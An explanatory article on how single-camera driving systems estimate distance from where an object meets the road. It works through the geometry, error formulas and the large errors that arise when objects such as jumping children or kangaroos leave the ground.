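# How driving systems judge distance from where an object meets the road, and what happens when it leaves the ground

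## Why a single camera needs assumptions to judge distance

Many driving systems estimate a person's distance from the point in the image where the person appears to touch the road. On a flat road, the higher that point is in the image, the farther away the person is. Suppose a car with a single forward-facing camera approaches a child bouncing on a pogo stick in the road. At the top of a bounce, the tip of the stick is in the air, so the lowest visible point is higher in the image than it would be if the stick were on the ground, and the system may place the child farther away than the child really is.

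Volvo ran into the same effect with kangaroos. Its technical manager in Australia, David Pickett, told the broadcaster ABC that a kangaroo in mid-flight "actually looks like it's further away, then it lands and it looks closer", as the World Economic Forum (2017) reported. By then, Volvo had studied kangaroos for 18 months at a nature reserve in Canberra but still could not reliably detect them on the road. Entrepreneur, in a story that first ran on PCMag, attributed the problem to Volvo's cars using the ground as their reference for distance. Pickett gave no figure for the error, and the system under development used radar as well as a camera, so the episode is better evidence that the effect occurs than of its size.

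None of this would matter if a camera could measure distance. It cannot, because of the way it forms an image.

### What a camera records

MIT CSAIL's *Pinhole image formation and linear perspective*, a chapter of an online textbook, begins by explaining that a bare sheet of paper in a lit room shows no picture because every point on it receives light from every object. If you put a barrier with a tiny hole in front of the paper, each point receives light from only one direction, and an image appears. This arrangement is the pinhole camera, which engineers use as a first approximation to real cameras with lenses.

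Each pixel of such a camera corresponds to a ray, a straight line that runs from the hole out into the scene. The object that sent the light lies somewhere along that ray, so the pixel gives the object's direction but not its distance. *Geometry and cameras*, a set of University of Washington lecture slides, calls this the single-view ambiguity.

An object's height in the image depends on both its real height and its distance, so image height alone cannot determine distance. If S is the real height, Z the distance and f the focal length (the distance from the pinhole to the image surface, counted in pixels), then the height in the image is h = fS/Z. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 1.2-metre child at 20 metres fills 60 rows of the image, as does a 1.8-metre adult at 30 metres or a six-centimetre toy figure at one metre. Multiplying S and Z by the same factor leaves h unchanged. *Gravity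 as a Reference for Estimating a Person's Height* (Bieler, 2019) describes size and distance as cancelling in perspective projection, which makes the problem ill-posed because a single image fits infinitely many scenes.

A driving system therefore has to bring in something from outside the image. It usually begins with a detector, a program that finds objects and draws a rectangle around each one, the bounding box. The contact point is the place in the image where the object appears to touch the road, and developers often take the middle of the box's bottom edge for it. They measure its position from the horizon row, the image row in which points at camera height appear when the road is flat. The calculations use these symbols:

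| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| f | focal length, in pixels |
| C | height of the camera above the road |
| y | pixels from the horizon row down to the contact point |
| Z | true distance to the object |
| Z' | estimated distance |
| e | height of the object's lowest visible point above the road |
| S | real height of the object |
| h | height of the object in the image, in pixels |

The value of e is zero for a child standing on the road and greater than zero for a raised object, meaning one that is jumping, hanging, carried or partly hidden.

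### The cues that fill the gap

Psychologists have long catalogued the cues to distance in a flat picture. Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, list eight: position in the image, overlap between objects, density of texture, converging lines, apparent size, shading, focus blur and the bluish haze over very distant things. Most are of little use on a road. Haze takes kilometres to build up, low image resolution hides fine texture and blur, and overlap shows which of two objects is nearer but not how far away either one is. For KITTI, a widely used collection of driving images, van Dijk and de Croon expected only position in the image and apparent size to help. A system with more than one image can use two further cues.

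**Contact with the ground.** The ray through the contact point meets the road surface at one place, which fixes the distance. On a flat road the calculation needs only the camera height, the focal length and the pixel count y. *Vision-based ACC with a single camera* (Stein, Mano and Shashua, 2003) examined how accurately a single camera could supply distances for cruise control. The method spread, and *Learning Object-Specific Distance From a Monocular Image* (Zhu, 2019) reported that most self-driving systems of the time took a point, usually on the lower edge of the bounding box, and projected it onto a map of the scene from above. The system doesn't need to know what the object is or how big it is, but the object must touch the road at its lowest visible point, the road must have a known shape, and the camera must have a known height and tilt. *Estimating distance to an object using a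 sequence of images* (Stein, Ferencz and Avni, 2012), a patent of the camera supplier Mobileye, attributes most of the range error to mistakes in finding the bottom edge of the vehicle ahead, mistakes in finding the horizon, and roads that are not flat. People use a similar cue, and context can mislead them too. Van Dijk and de Croon review an experiment in which a ceiling-like background reversed the cue's usual effect, so that objects lower in the field of view looked farther away.

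**Known size.** If a system knows an object's real height or width, S, it can rearrange the size equation to get the distance, Z' = fS/h. The object need not touch the ground. Systems that detect traffic at night have used the spacing between a pair of headlamps this way, according to the survey in Ewecker, Asan and colleagues (2021), *Provident Vehicle Detection at Night for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*. The method in the Mobileye patent uses the width of a vehicle or the height of a pedestrian. It measures that dimension over several frames, smooths the result with a Kalman filter (a procedure that keeps a running estimate and corrects it with each new measurement), and computes the distance from the smoothed value. Any error in S causes the same percentage error in the distance. Cars are similar enough in width for a typical value to be useful, but people's heights vary widely.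 A system that assumes every pedestrian is 1.7 metres tall will place a 1.2-metre child who is 20 metres away at about 28 metres.

**Motion between frames.** A moving car can estimate distance by comparing camera frames, because the images of near objects change more between frames than those of distant ones. If the car drives 1.5 metres towards a standing child and the child's image grows from 60 pixels to just under 65, the child must be 18.5 metres away at the second frame. The calculation doesn't need the child's real height, because it is the same in both frames. Engineers call the general technique structure from motion. It requires an accurate figure for the car's own movement and, in its simple form, an object that stands still. If the child walks away at a tenth of the car's speed, the image grows more slowly and the estimate comes out 11 per cent too large. The error is worst for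 a vehicle that keeps pace with the camera car, because its image hardly changes and the calculation places it immensely far away. Google Research's *A Structured Approach to Unsupervised Depth Learning from Monocular Videos* identifies this case as previously difficult and solves it by modelling each object's movement separately.

Two cameras side by side record the same object along two different rays, which cross at the object. The nearer the object, the more its position shifts between the two images. This shift distinguishes a small, near object from a large, far one, as the lecture slides *Pinhole and Stereo* point out, without relying on the road. The Mobileye patent notes that the two cameras must be well aligned, and Cvijetic, in *To Go the Distance, We Built Systems That Could Better Perceive It*, an engineering post from the chip maker NVIDIA, adds that they must take their pictures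 at the same moment. For example, with cameras 30 centimetres apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a child 20 metres away shifts by 15 pixels between the images. If one camera fires a hundredth of a second late while the child moves sideways at two metres per second, the shift changes by one pixel, which changes the distance estimate by more than a metre. NVIDIA gave this sensitivity as its reason for working with one camera.

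A neural network that predicts distance from a single image also relies on assumptions. Van Dijk and de Croon point out that networks can learn from examples to use cues that are hard to program by hand, such as apparent size. But the image still contains no measurement of distance, so the network's accuracy depends on whether regularities in its training images also hold on the road.

Ewecker and colleagues, a team led from Porsche, similarly concluded that every camera method has advantages and drawbacks and depends on certain assumptions being valid. They also show why developers accepted those assumptions. A United Nations regulation on automatic high beams requires the sensor system to detect an oncoming vehicle at 400 metres or more. In 2021 the team judged that radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) could not do so reliably at that range, and a single sensor also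 costs less. Most of the night-time systems in their survey used the ground to judge distance. The regulation sets its requirement for "a straight level road", which satisfies one of the ground method's two assumptions, that the road is flat.

### Two assumptions about the ground

The ground method relies on two assumptions that sources often treat as one. The flat-ground assumption is that the road is a plane at a known height below the camera. The ground-contact assumption is that the object's lowest visible point lies on the road surface, whether or not that surface is flat.

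According to the background section of *Distance to obstacle detection in autonomous machine applications*, an NVIDIA patent (Yang, Jujjavarapu and colleagues, 2021), conventional systems take the ground to be flat and therefore also assume that the bottom of the bounding box is on the ground. The second assumption does not follow from the first, because an object can be above flat ground, as a child is when jumping in a level car park. *Integration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Full-Vehicle Level*, a study of cruise control, combines the assumptions about the road's shape and the target's contact with it by requiring the target to stand on the same planar surface as the car.

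The confusion is understandable, since the two failures can look identical in the image. Picture a child standing 20 metres ahead where the road has risen by 30 centimetres, and then a child at the same distance over a flat road, 30 centimetres up in mid-bounce. In both cases the child's lowest point falls in the same image row. A calculation that takes the road to be flat and the child to be on it returns the same distance for both, and that distance is too large. (A road that falls away has the opposite effect, and the estimate comes out too small.)

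The two cases need different remedies, however. For the child on the slope, the system needs a better model of the road. The cruise-control study mentions using lane markings to correct for a road that is not flat, and the Mobileye patent lists several ways to refine the position of the horizon, including from the shape of the road and the camera's pitching. Once the system accounts for the slope, the contact point gives the right distance again. The flat road model was already correct for the child in the air, and improving it would not fix the distance, because the ray through the tip of the pogo stick passes above the road at the child's position and meets the surface only somewhere behind the child.

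This distinction matters when a newer method is said to have removed the old assumption. According to Cvijetic, NVIDIA trained a network on distances from radar and lidar so that it could judge distance from one camera even when the car was driving up or down a hill. That claim concerns the assumption that the ground is flat. Cvijetic does not mention objects in the air, and a network could handle hills well while still depending on every object touching the road.

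### What an error in distance does to the car

Three common functions use the distance. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set gap to the vehicle ahead. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a collision is close and the driver has not reacted. Lane-change functions check that the neighbouring lane has room before steering the car into it.

An overestimate makes a braking function act late or not at all. A car travelling at 14 metres per second, about 50 kilometres per hour, needs 14 metres to stop if it can slow by seven metres per second every second. If its emergency braking starts when the estimated distance falls to 18 metres, an accurate estimate leaves a margin of four metres. But if the pogo stick makes the estimate 50 percent too large, the child is only 12 metres away when braking begins, and the car reaches the child at about 19 kilometres per hour. Real systems also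 consider speed and the object's likely path, but an overestimate still makes the object seem less urgent. An overestimate is also the dangerous error in a lane change, because a gap that looks large enough may be too small.

If the system underestimates the distance, it acts too early. The car brakes hard for a pedestrian who would have left the lane in time, or cruise control slows for a vehicle that is still far ahead. Needless braking is less dangerous than missed braking to whoever is in front, but it can surprise the driver behind, and people who often experience it may stop trusting the function or switch it off. Cvijetic attributes missed braking to overestimates and needless braking to underestimates. The background section of the patent by Yang and colleagues reverses these, apparently through a drafting error.

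## Calculating distance from the point where an object meets the road

The ground method rests on one pair of similar triangles. Picture the camera from the side, level, at height C above a flat road. A horizontal line runs forward from the pinhole, and a ray runs from the pinhole down to the place where a pedestrian's shoes touch the road. Out in the scene, the ray drops by C over a distance Z. Inside the camera, the same ray drops by y pixels over the focal length f. Both triangles have the same angle at the pinhole, so their sides are in the same proportion, y/f = C/Z, which rearranges to

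Z = fC/y

If a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels is mounted 1.4 metres above the road, the feet of a pedestrian 20 metres away appear 70 pixels below the horizon row in the image, because 1,000 × 1.4 / 20 = 70. The driving system reverses this calculation, dividing 1,400 by the measured 70 pixels to get 20 metres. At 40 metres the feet appear 35 pixels below the horizon row, and at 60 metres about 23.

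The formula is the size equation from the previous section, h = fS/Z, with the camera height C in place of the object's height S. On a flat road, the horizon row crosses every object taller than C at height C. With the camera 1.4 metres above the road, the part of the pedestrian below that row is 1.4 metres tall, for any pedestrian taller than that. The ground method therefore also calculates distance from a known size, but that size is the camera's height, which an engineer can measure.

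### From an image to a distance

*Real-time Prediction of Automotive Collision Risk from Monocular Video* (Phillips, Madigan and colleagues, 2019) describes a complete system of this kind, which a team from Stanford University and the insurer Allstate built from a webcam and a gaming laptop. A neural network detects the vehicles in each frame, and a tracker follows each vehicle between frames by matching its bounding boxes. The system takes the bottom edge of the box as the place where the rear of the vehicle meets the road. It gets the horizon row from the vanishing point, where lines that are parallel in the world, such as lane markings, appear to converge in the image. It then counts the rows between the bottom edge and the horizon and applies the formula.

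For example, in an image with 1,080 rows numbered from the top, the horizon might be at row 540 and the bottom of the box at row 610. That 70-row difference gives a distance of 20 metres from the example camera. The method in the Mobileye patent by Stein and colleagues then subtracts the distance from the camera to the front bumper, because the bumper is the part that would hit something.

Phillips and colleagues parked vehicles at ten known distances between 5 and 15 metres and found an average error of about 13 centimetres. When the car was moving and the other vehicle was 10 to 15 metres away, the errors ranged from 2 to 45 centimetres. The moving test is weaker evidence because the team had no independent instrument to measure the true distance, so they estimated it from the vehicle's width in the image. Both tests covered only short distances, where mistakes affect the estimate least.

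### How the error grows with distance

Suppose the detector draws the bottom of the box one pixel too high. The system then divides by y − 1 instead of y, and the distance comes out too large. Differentiating Z = fC/y gives a change of fC/y² metres per pixel, and substituting y = fC/Z turns this into

error per pixel ≈ Z²/(fC)

With the example camera, a one-pixel error changes the distance estimate by 400/1,400, or about 0.3 metres, at 20 metres. At 60 metres, it changes the estimate by 3,600/1,400, or about 2.6 metres, so tripling the distance makes the error nine times as large. As a share of the distance, the error is Z/(fC), which rises from 1.4 per cent to 4.3 per cent. Between 5 and 15 metres, the range that Phillips and colleagues tested, a one-pixel error changes the estimate by only 2 to 16 centimetres.

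Doubling the focal length or the camera height would halve these figures. But a longer focal length narrows the view unless the image sensor is also larger, and the height of the windscreen limits how high a camera can be mounted behind it.

Finding the bottom edge to within a pixel is hard because the underside of a car is typically 30 to 40 centimetres above the road, and the place where its rear would meet the road is in shadow. The software in the Mobileye patent uses this shadow by day, looking for a dark band under the car. At night, it looks for a bright strip of road lit by the car's own lamps. It gives extra weight to an edge that ends at the wheels, and assumes the edge is near its position in the previous frame. The sun need not be overhead, because at 45 degrees, according to the patent, the shadow shifts the distance only by the height of the car's underside.

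A wrong horizon row causes larger errors. A car's nose dips when it brakes, rises when it accelerates, and does both in turn over a bump. Engineers call this rotation pitch. If the nose dips by half a degree, everything in the example camera's image moves up by about 8.7 pixels. Without a correction, the system still measures from the old horizon row, so its value of y is about 8.7 pixels too small.

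| True distance | Pixels below the horizon row | Error from one pixel | Estimate if the nose dips half a degree | Estimate if the nose rises half a degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 70 | 0.3 m | 22.9 m | 17.8 m |
| 60 m | 23.3 | 2.6 m | 96 m | 44 m |
| 100 m | 14 | 7.1 m | 266 m | 62 m |

At 20 metres the dip adds 14 per cent to the estimated distance, which a cautious braking function might tolerate. At 60 metres it adds 60 per cent. At about 160 metres the contact point reaches the old horizon row, where y is zero and the formula can't give a distance. Braking makes the nose dip, so a system that doesn't detect the dip will judge the obstacle to be farther away than it is while the car is braking.

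The 2003 cruise-control paper by Stein and colleagues derived bounds on how accurately a given camera arrangement can measure distance and range rate, and used them to work out what a system would have to do to perform well. The team then put the system in a test vehicle. Adrian (2025), in *Monocular Vision Methods for Vehicle Distance Estimation*, a post on the site of a circuit-board supplier, gives the paper's errors as about 5 per cent at 44 metres and 10 per cent at 90 metres. Adrian's report is second-hand, and although it calls these figures measurements, they may well be calculated bounds rather than results from the road. In the formula, an error of exactly one pixel produces both figures if fC is 900, as it would be for a camera 1.2 metres up with a focal length of 750 pixels.

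### Closing speed from the change in image size

Cruise control needs both the distance and the range rate, which is the speed at which the distance changes. Phillips and colleagues calculated the range rate by subtracting one distance from the next and dividing by the time between them. Wang and Horn (2017), in *Time-to-Contact Control for Safety and Reliability of Self-driving Cars*, object that this amplifies the noise in the distance measurements. If two frames are a tenth of a second apart, an error of 0.3 metres in one of the distances becomes an error of three metres per second in the speed.

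Pitch causes even larger errors. Suppose a car approaches a stationary vehicle at ten metres per second, and the distance shrinks from 20 metres to 19 between two frames a tenth of a second apart. If the car's nose dips by half a degree in that time, the formula gives 20 metres and then 21.6, so the stationary vehicle appears to be pulling away at 16 metres per second.

The width of the vehicle in the image is a better guide, because pitch moves the image up or down but hardly changes its size. A vehicle 1.8 metres wide fills 90 pixels at 20 metres and 94.7 pixels at 19 metres. The ratio of the two widths, s, is 1.053, and it equals the ratio of the two distances whatever the vehicle's real width. If Δt is the time between the frames, then at the second frame

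time to contact = Δt/(s − 1)

range rate = −Z(s − 1)/Δt

In the example, the time to contact is 0.1/0.053, or 1.9 seconds, and with Z at 19 metres the range rate is −10 metres per second. Only the range rate requires a distance. *Time to Contact Relative to a Planar Surface* likewise explains that a single camera cannot recover distance or speed without further information, but can recover their ratio, even when uncalibrated. An error in the distance therefore causes a proportional error in the range rate. If the ground method places the vehicle 10 per cent too far away, the closing speed is also 10 per cent too high, but the time to contact is still correct.

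This method needs a precise measurement of the width. In the example, an error of one pixel in the 94.7-pixel width changes the calculated closing speed by about two metres per second, which is little better than the subtraction method. Comparing frames further apart helps, and so does matching the whole image of the vehicle instead of only its two edges.

### Why the method suited early products

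In Automotive Engineering's *Mobileye on the Road*, Mobileye's founder, Amnon Shashua, recalls proposing to carmakers that one camera and a chip could supply time to contact and collision warnings. They replied that radar already measured range. A camera that also measured range, even roughly, could do the job with a single inexpensive sensor, and the same images could show lane markings, which radar cannot detect.

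The calculation takes very little time. In the system that Phillips and colleagues built, the detector took about 121 milliseconds per frame, while calculating distance and speed together took 0.3 milliseconds. Only the detector needs training. *Real time vehicle distance estimation using single view geometry* (Ali, 2020) defended the method on these grounds even after neural networks had become common, and reported that it was more accurate than both end-to-end networks and the radar data in the comparison. Ali limits this claim to flat roads, on which the result depends.

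Cruise control was also a relatively easy first use. It follows vehicles, which almost always have their wheels on the road, and it is mostly used on highways, where gradients change slowly. An error of 10 per cent only turns a two-second gap into 1.8 or 2.2 seconds, and the error shrinks as the vehicle ahead gets closer. Emergency functions took longer to move to cameras alone. *Development of a Camera-Based Forward Collision Alert System*, published in 2011, noted that no production vehicle then used a camera as its only sensor for forward-collision alerts. The system it describes calculated time to collision from the change in image size.

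### Correcting for roads that are not flat

The formula holds on a steady hill because the car tilts with the road, so the road is still a plane at the same height below the camera. The estimate is wrong when the gradient changes between the car and the object. Suppose the road is level for ten metres ahead of the example camera and then climbs at 3 per cent. A pedestrian at 20 metres stands 30 centimetres above the plane used in the formula, so the estimate is about 25 metres. A pedestrian at 60 metres stands 1.5 metres above that plane, which is higher than the camera, so the contact point is above the horizon row and the formula gives no distance.

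**Finding the horizon in every frame.** The Mobileye patent describes a system that combines four estimates of the horizon row. The first is the row set when the camera was installed, the second is the vanishing point of the lane markings, and the third is the previous row corrected for pitch, which the system gets from the images or a motion sensor. The fourth is calculated from the car's speed and the movement of points on the road surface in the image. For example, suppose the nose has dipped by half a degree and the car drives one metre towards a mark on the road 20 metres away. Using the wrong horizon row, the system measures the distance to the mark as 22.9 metres before the move and 21.6 metres after it, a change of 1.3 metres. Since the car has moved only one metre, the horizon row must be wrong, and the system can solve for the row that makes the measured change one metre. It then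 chooses the row that best fits all four estimates, giving more weight to those it has reason to trust, such as the vanishing point when the lane markings are clear.

Ali also estimates the horizon from the lane boundaries. This works well for pitch, which affects the whole image equally, but less well for a road that changes gradient. A single horizon row describes a single plane, which cannot fit both a level stretch of road and a climb.

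**Using a map.** If the car has a map of the road's shape, it can follow the ray through the contact point to where it meets the mapped surface, instead of assuming the road is flat. For the pedestrian at 20 metres in the example, the ray starts at a height of 1.4 metres, falls by 5.5 centimetres per metre, and meets the 3 per cent climb at 20 metres. But the car must know where it is on the map. If its position is wrong by two metres, so that the climb seems to start at 12 metres instead of ten, the calculated distance becomes 20.7 metres.

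VSI Labs (2019), a research firm, listed four ways in which Mobileye then obtained the distance to an object. One was still the method described in this section, a visual estimate of the ground plane. The others were triangulation from several cameras, a neural network trained on distances from sensors such as lidar, and road models from Mobileye's map.

**Fitting a plane under each vehicle.** *The Earth ain't Flat* (Ansari, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that fits a separate plane to the road under each vehicle, instead of one plane to the whole road. It assumes only that the patch directly beneath each vehicle is flat, and each patch can have its own height and tilt. The system estimates the plane from nearby lane markings of known size. Where there are none, it picks out the road pixels around the vehicle in three consecutive frames, triangulates their positions from the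 movement of the car carrying the camera, and fits a plane through them. The known height of the camera sets the scale.

A neural network then locates 36 points on the vehicle, such as its lamps, wheel centres and roof corners, and the system fits a wireframe model of a car to them. It adjusts the plane and the model together to find the combination that best matches the image. Neighbouring vehicles must have similar planes, because roads rarely change abruptly, and the search favours upright solutions, because even the steepest streets slope by less than 25 degrees.

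Ansari and colleagues compared the result with an earlier wireframe method and with a version of their own system that kept all vehicles on one plane. The table gives the average position error. KITTI is the collection of real driving images from the previous section, and SYNTHIA-SF is a set of computer-generated scenes with very steep streets.

| Test images | Earlier method | New system, one shared plane | New system, a plane per vehicle |
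|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, all selected sequences | 2.61 m | 1.00 m | 0.86 m |
| KITTI, roads with slopes or banking | 2.55 m | 0.95 m | 0.67 m |
| SYNTHIA-SF, steep streets | 76.34 m | 32.03 m | 0.92 m |

Most of the improvement on KITTI seems to come from changes such as the more detailed wireframe, rather than from the ground plane, which Ansari and colleagues credit. The middle column shows that the error had already fallen from 2.61 metres to 1.00 before each vehicle got its own plane, and the separate planes removed only another 14 centimetres. They mattered much more on the steep streets, although that result rests on about 200 vehicles in artificial scenes. Assuming flat ground causes little error on ordinary roads but very large errors on San Francisco's hills, and giving each vehicle its own plane largely removes them.

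### The assumption that remains

None of these corrections tests whether the object is on the road. Even with a good model of the road surface, the system still takes the point where the ray meets that surface as the object's position. Phillips and colleagues are unusually open about this assumption, writing that the rear of a vehicle must meet the ground plane since "otherwise we would have bigger issues in the scene". That is reasonable for cars, but it is a poor argument for children and kangaroos, which can leave the ground without anything else having gone wrong.

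In the Mobileye patent, contact is part of the vocabulary. The patent defines the "bottom edge" of an object as a line on the road surface, so a bottom edge in the air is a contradiction in terms. The assumption also gets into the part of the method that seems to avoid it, the distance from a vehicle's smoothed width. The system has to learn the width from somewhere, and it does so by measuring w, the width in pixels, and converting it with the ground formula:

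real width = wC/y

If a vehicle is 90 pixels wide in the image and its bottom edge is 70 pixels below the horizon row, the system calculates that it is 1.8 metres wide and 20 metres away. If the system always places the bottom edge 15 pixels too high, it calculates a width of 2.3 metres and a distance of 25 metres. Smoothing removes errors that vary randomly from frame to frame, but not a persistent error like this one. The calculated width is consistent with the wrong distance because the system derives the width from that distance.

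As it searches for the best fit, the system that Ansari and colleagues built penalises any gap between the base of the car and the road plane. It also penalises points along the base, such as those on the bumpers and wheels, that lie off the plane. Without these penalties, the search can slide the car nearer or farther along the camera's line of sight with little change in the image. If a car had left the ground, the penalties would pull the estimate towards the place where the line of sight meets the road. The wireframe's known dimensions would pull it the other way, and the result would depend on how strongly the designers had weighted each. The published tests don't show what that result would be, because they used only vehicles standing on roads or pavements.

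## What happens to the estimate when an object leaves the ground

When an object's lowest visible point is above the road, the ground formula still returns a distance, but that distance is wrong. The same similar triangles give the size of the error. This applies to any system that projects the contact point onto the road surface. Experiments are needed to determine whether neural networks make the same error.

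### The raised-object formula

Suppose a child at distance Z jumps, so that the soles of the child's shoes are at height e above a flat road. The ray from the camera to the shoes now drops by C − e instead of C. The shoes therefore appear f(C − e)/Z pixels below the horizon row, which is fewer than before. The system has no value for e, so it divides fC by this smaller number of pixels, and the result is

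Z' = ZC/(C − e)

With the example camera, 1.4 metres up with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a child standing 20 metres away has shoes 70 pixels below the horizon row. If the child jumps 35 centimetres, the shoes move up to 52.5 pixels below it, and the estimated distance becomes 1,400/52.5, or 26.7 metres, which is a third too large.

The estimate is also a third too large at every other distance, because the ratio Z'/Z depends only on e and C. A child jumping at 10 metres appears to be at 13.3 metres, and one at 60 metres appears to be at 80. The focal length cancels out, so a sharper camera or a longer lens doesn't help. Mounting the camera higher reduces the error. A lorry with its camera at 2.4 metres would place the same child 17 per cent too far away, while a low sports car with its camera at 1.2 metres would place the child 41 per cent too far away.

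Small horizon errors instead cause a distance error that grows roughly with the square of the distance, as *Analytical Modeling and Correction of Distance Error in Homography-Based Ground-Plane Mapping* (2026) also derives. The error for the raised child grows only in proportion to the distance. Each pixel of shift adds more error at long range, but the jump shifts the shoes by fewer pixels the farther away the child is, 17.5 at 20 metres and about six at 60. *CamLoc* (2018), which describes a system that locates pedestrians by projecting them onto the floor from a fixed camera, also uses similar triangles to show that the location error grows in proportion to the distance.

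The jump and a half-degree dip of the car's nose cause equal errors at about 40 metres, and closer than that the jump causes the larger error. The two errors also add up. If the driver brakes for the child at 20 metres and the nose dips by half a degree during the jump, the estimate is 32 metres.

Small heights do little damage, since the error is roughly e/C when e is small. Shoes five centimetres off the road add under 4 per cent. As e approaches the camera height, however, the estimate grows without limit:

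| Height of the lowest visible point | Estimate for an object at 20 metres |
|---|---|
| 0.05 m | 20.7 m |
| 0.35 m | 26.7 m |
| 0.70 m | 40 m |
| 1.05 m | 80 m |
| 1.30 m | 280 m |
| 1.40 m | none (division by zero) |
| 1.60 m | −140 m |

When the object's lowest point is 1.4 metres above the road, it lies on the horizon row, so y is zero and the ray runs parallel to the road. Above that height the ray climbs, y is negative, and the formula gives a negative distance, which places the object behind the camera. Software can easily recognise a negative distance as an error, but a wrong estimate of 40 or 80 metres is more troublesome because it looks plausible.

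### One hop through time

A jumping child's height changes from frame to frame, and so does the error. Only gravity affects the motion after takeoff, so a child who rises 0.35 metres takes off at √(2 × 9.81 × 0.35), or 2.6 metres per second, and lands 0.53 seconds later. Suppose the child jumps straight up when the car is 20 metres away and closing at ten metres per second.

| Time since take-off | Height of the shoes | True distance | Estimated distance | Range rate of the estimate |
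|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 | 20.0 m | 20.0 m | +27 m/s |
| 0.1 s | 0.21 m | 19.0 m | 22.4 m | +19 m/s |
| 0.2 s | 0.33 m | 18.0 m | 23.5 m | +1 m/s |
| 0.27 s | 0.35 m | 17.3 m | 23.1 m | −13 m/s |
| 0.4 s | 0.26 m | 16.0 m | 19.7 m | −35 m/s |
| 0.53 s | 0 | 14.7 m | 14.7 m | −37 m/s |

The true range rate is −10 metres per second in every row. The distance estimate is correct at take-off and on landing half a second later, but the child seems to recede at 27 metres per second (nearly 100 kilometres per hour) at take-off and to approach at 37 metres per second on landing.

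These figures come from differentiating the raised-object formula. If the car closes at speed V and the shoes rise at speed u, then

range rate of the estimate = −VC/(C − e) + ZCu/(C − e)²

The first term is the real closing speed, enlarged by the same factor as the distance. At the top of the hop, u is zero, so only this term remains, giving −13 metres per second. The second term converts the shoes' vertical movement into movement along the road. At take-off it is 20 × 2.62/1.4, or 37 metres per second, much larger than the 10 metres per second that the car contributes. When the child lands, 14.7 metres away, the second term is −27 metres per second.

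The second term also grows with distance. A child who takes off 60 metres away seems to recede at about 100 metres per second. The term shrinks only slowly as hops get smaller, because take-off speed depends on the square root of the hop's height. A five-centimetre hop at 20 metres puts the distance estimate off by at most 4 per cent, but at take-off it makes an object approaching at ten metres per second appear to retreat at four. So a system that calculates speed by subtracting successive distances will get the speed badly wrong during hops that barely affect the distances themselves.

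Averaging over the hop gives the correct speed but not the correct distance. The estimates at the start and end of the hop, 20 and 14.7 metres, are both correct, so the average range rate is also correct, at −10 metres per second. Every estimate in between is too large, by an average of 21 per cent over the time in the air, so averaging more frames won't cancel the error. The effect on braking depends on how the system tracks objects.

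A real child won't follow the table exactly. Gravity determines the path of the body's centre of mass, which Bieler's *Gravity as a Reference for Estimating a Person's Height from Video* tracks to work out a jumper's height. The shoes follow the same curve only if the legs stay in the same position relative to the body. A child who tucks up both knees raises the shoes higher, and one who lands with bent legs touches down later. Bieler also found that most of the error in real recordings came from locating the joints, and the bottom edge of a bounding box around moving feet will jitter too.

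A pogo stick adds a second error. The rider stands on pegs partway up the stick, so the rider's shoes stay above the road even when the tip is on it. If the thin tube below the pegs is three centimetres across, it covers only 1.5 pixels at 20 metres, and a detector trained on pedestrians could easily end the bounding box at the shoes.

Suppose the rider is 20 metres away and the stick's pegs are 25 centimetres above its tip. If the box leaves out the stick, the estimated distance is 24.3 metres while the tip is on the road. At the top of a 35-centimetre bounce, the rider's shoes are 60 centimetres above the road and the estimate is 35 metres, compared with 26.7 metres if the box includes the stick. At take-off, with the car closing at ten metres per second, the rider seems to recede at 43 metres per second if the box leaves out the stick, and at 27 if it includes it.

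The height of the pegs changes by only a few centimetres as the spring compresses, so the error they cause is nearly constant and harder to notice than the error from the bounce. The estimated distance stays at about 1.22 times the true one. The closing speed is therefore also about 22 per cent too high, the time to contact is correct, and the distance shrinks as smoothly as it would for a real pedestrian farther away. If the detector detects the stick in only some frames, the estimate jumps between 20 and 24.3 metres while the rider stays in one place.

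### Height and slope look the same

An object raised by e at distance Z has its lowest point in the same image row as an object standing at Z on a road that climbs at a grade of e/Z from the point directly below the camera. For the bouncing child in the first section, that grade is 0.35/20, or 1.75 per cent.

All of these scenes put the child's shoes 52.5 pixels below the horizon row that the system uses:

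- The child stands on a flat road 26.7 metres away.
- The child is 35 centimetres up in a jump, 20 metres away.
- The child stands 20 metres away on a road that climbs at 1.75 per cent.
- The child stands 20 metres away on a road that is level for ten metres and then climbs at 3.5 per cent.
- The child stands on a flat road 20 metres away, and the nose of the car has dipped by one degree.

The system measures only one number, the row, but the scenes differ in at least two, the distance and the height, so measuring the row more carefully cannot distinguish them. A system that assumes the ground is flat and the object touches it will always interpret the image as the first scene.

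A slope of 1.75 per cent is gentle, and the slope that mimics the same jump falls to 0.6 per cent at 60 metres. To tell a jump from a slope at that range, a system would have to know the height of the road 60 metres ahead with an error well below 35 centimetres. This is difficult even for a fixed installation. *Object level footprint uncertainty quantification in infrastructure based sensing* (2023), a study of roadside cameras, warns that undulating ground can cause substantial errors even when the camera's height has been surveyed very accurately.

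A raised object can also distort the estimate of the ground itself. *Single View Physical Distance Estimation using Human Pose* (2021) describes a method that estimates the ground plane from the people in a picture and then uses it to measure the distances between them. The calibration became inaccurate when people on a staircase were in view, because they don't stand on the same plane as everyone else. Small elevations had little effect. Since such a method uses the same plane for every distance, a single raised person can cause errors in the distances between people who are standing on the ground.

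A hop is indistinguishable from a rise in the road only when the system has a single object in a single image. If a parked car next to the child has its wheels where a flat road would put them, the road beneath the child probably hasn't risen. The slope needed to explain the hop would also have to climb from zero to 2 per cent and return to zero within half a second, and roads don't change slope that way. The ground formula uses only the bottom edge of one box, so the system has to look for this evidence separately.

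### Volvo and the kangaroos

Volvo's work in Australia is the best-documented case of a carmaker encountering this effect. The company initially focused on a different problem, recognising Australian species. At the Adelaide launch of the V40 hatchback, its vehicle line director, Hakan Abrahamsson, said Volvo's forthcoming animal detection would simply need calibration to do this. According to GoAuto's *Volvo readying roo recognition*, he described the task as "mapping what they look like". CarAdvice's *Volvo Animal Detection* reported that the first version would concentrate on larger animals such as moose and cows, which do the most damage, and that Volvo would test later versions in Australia.

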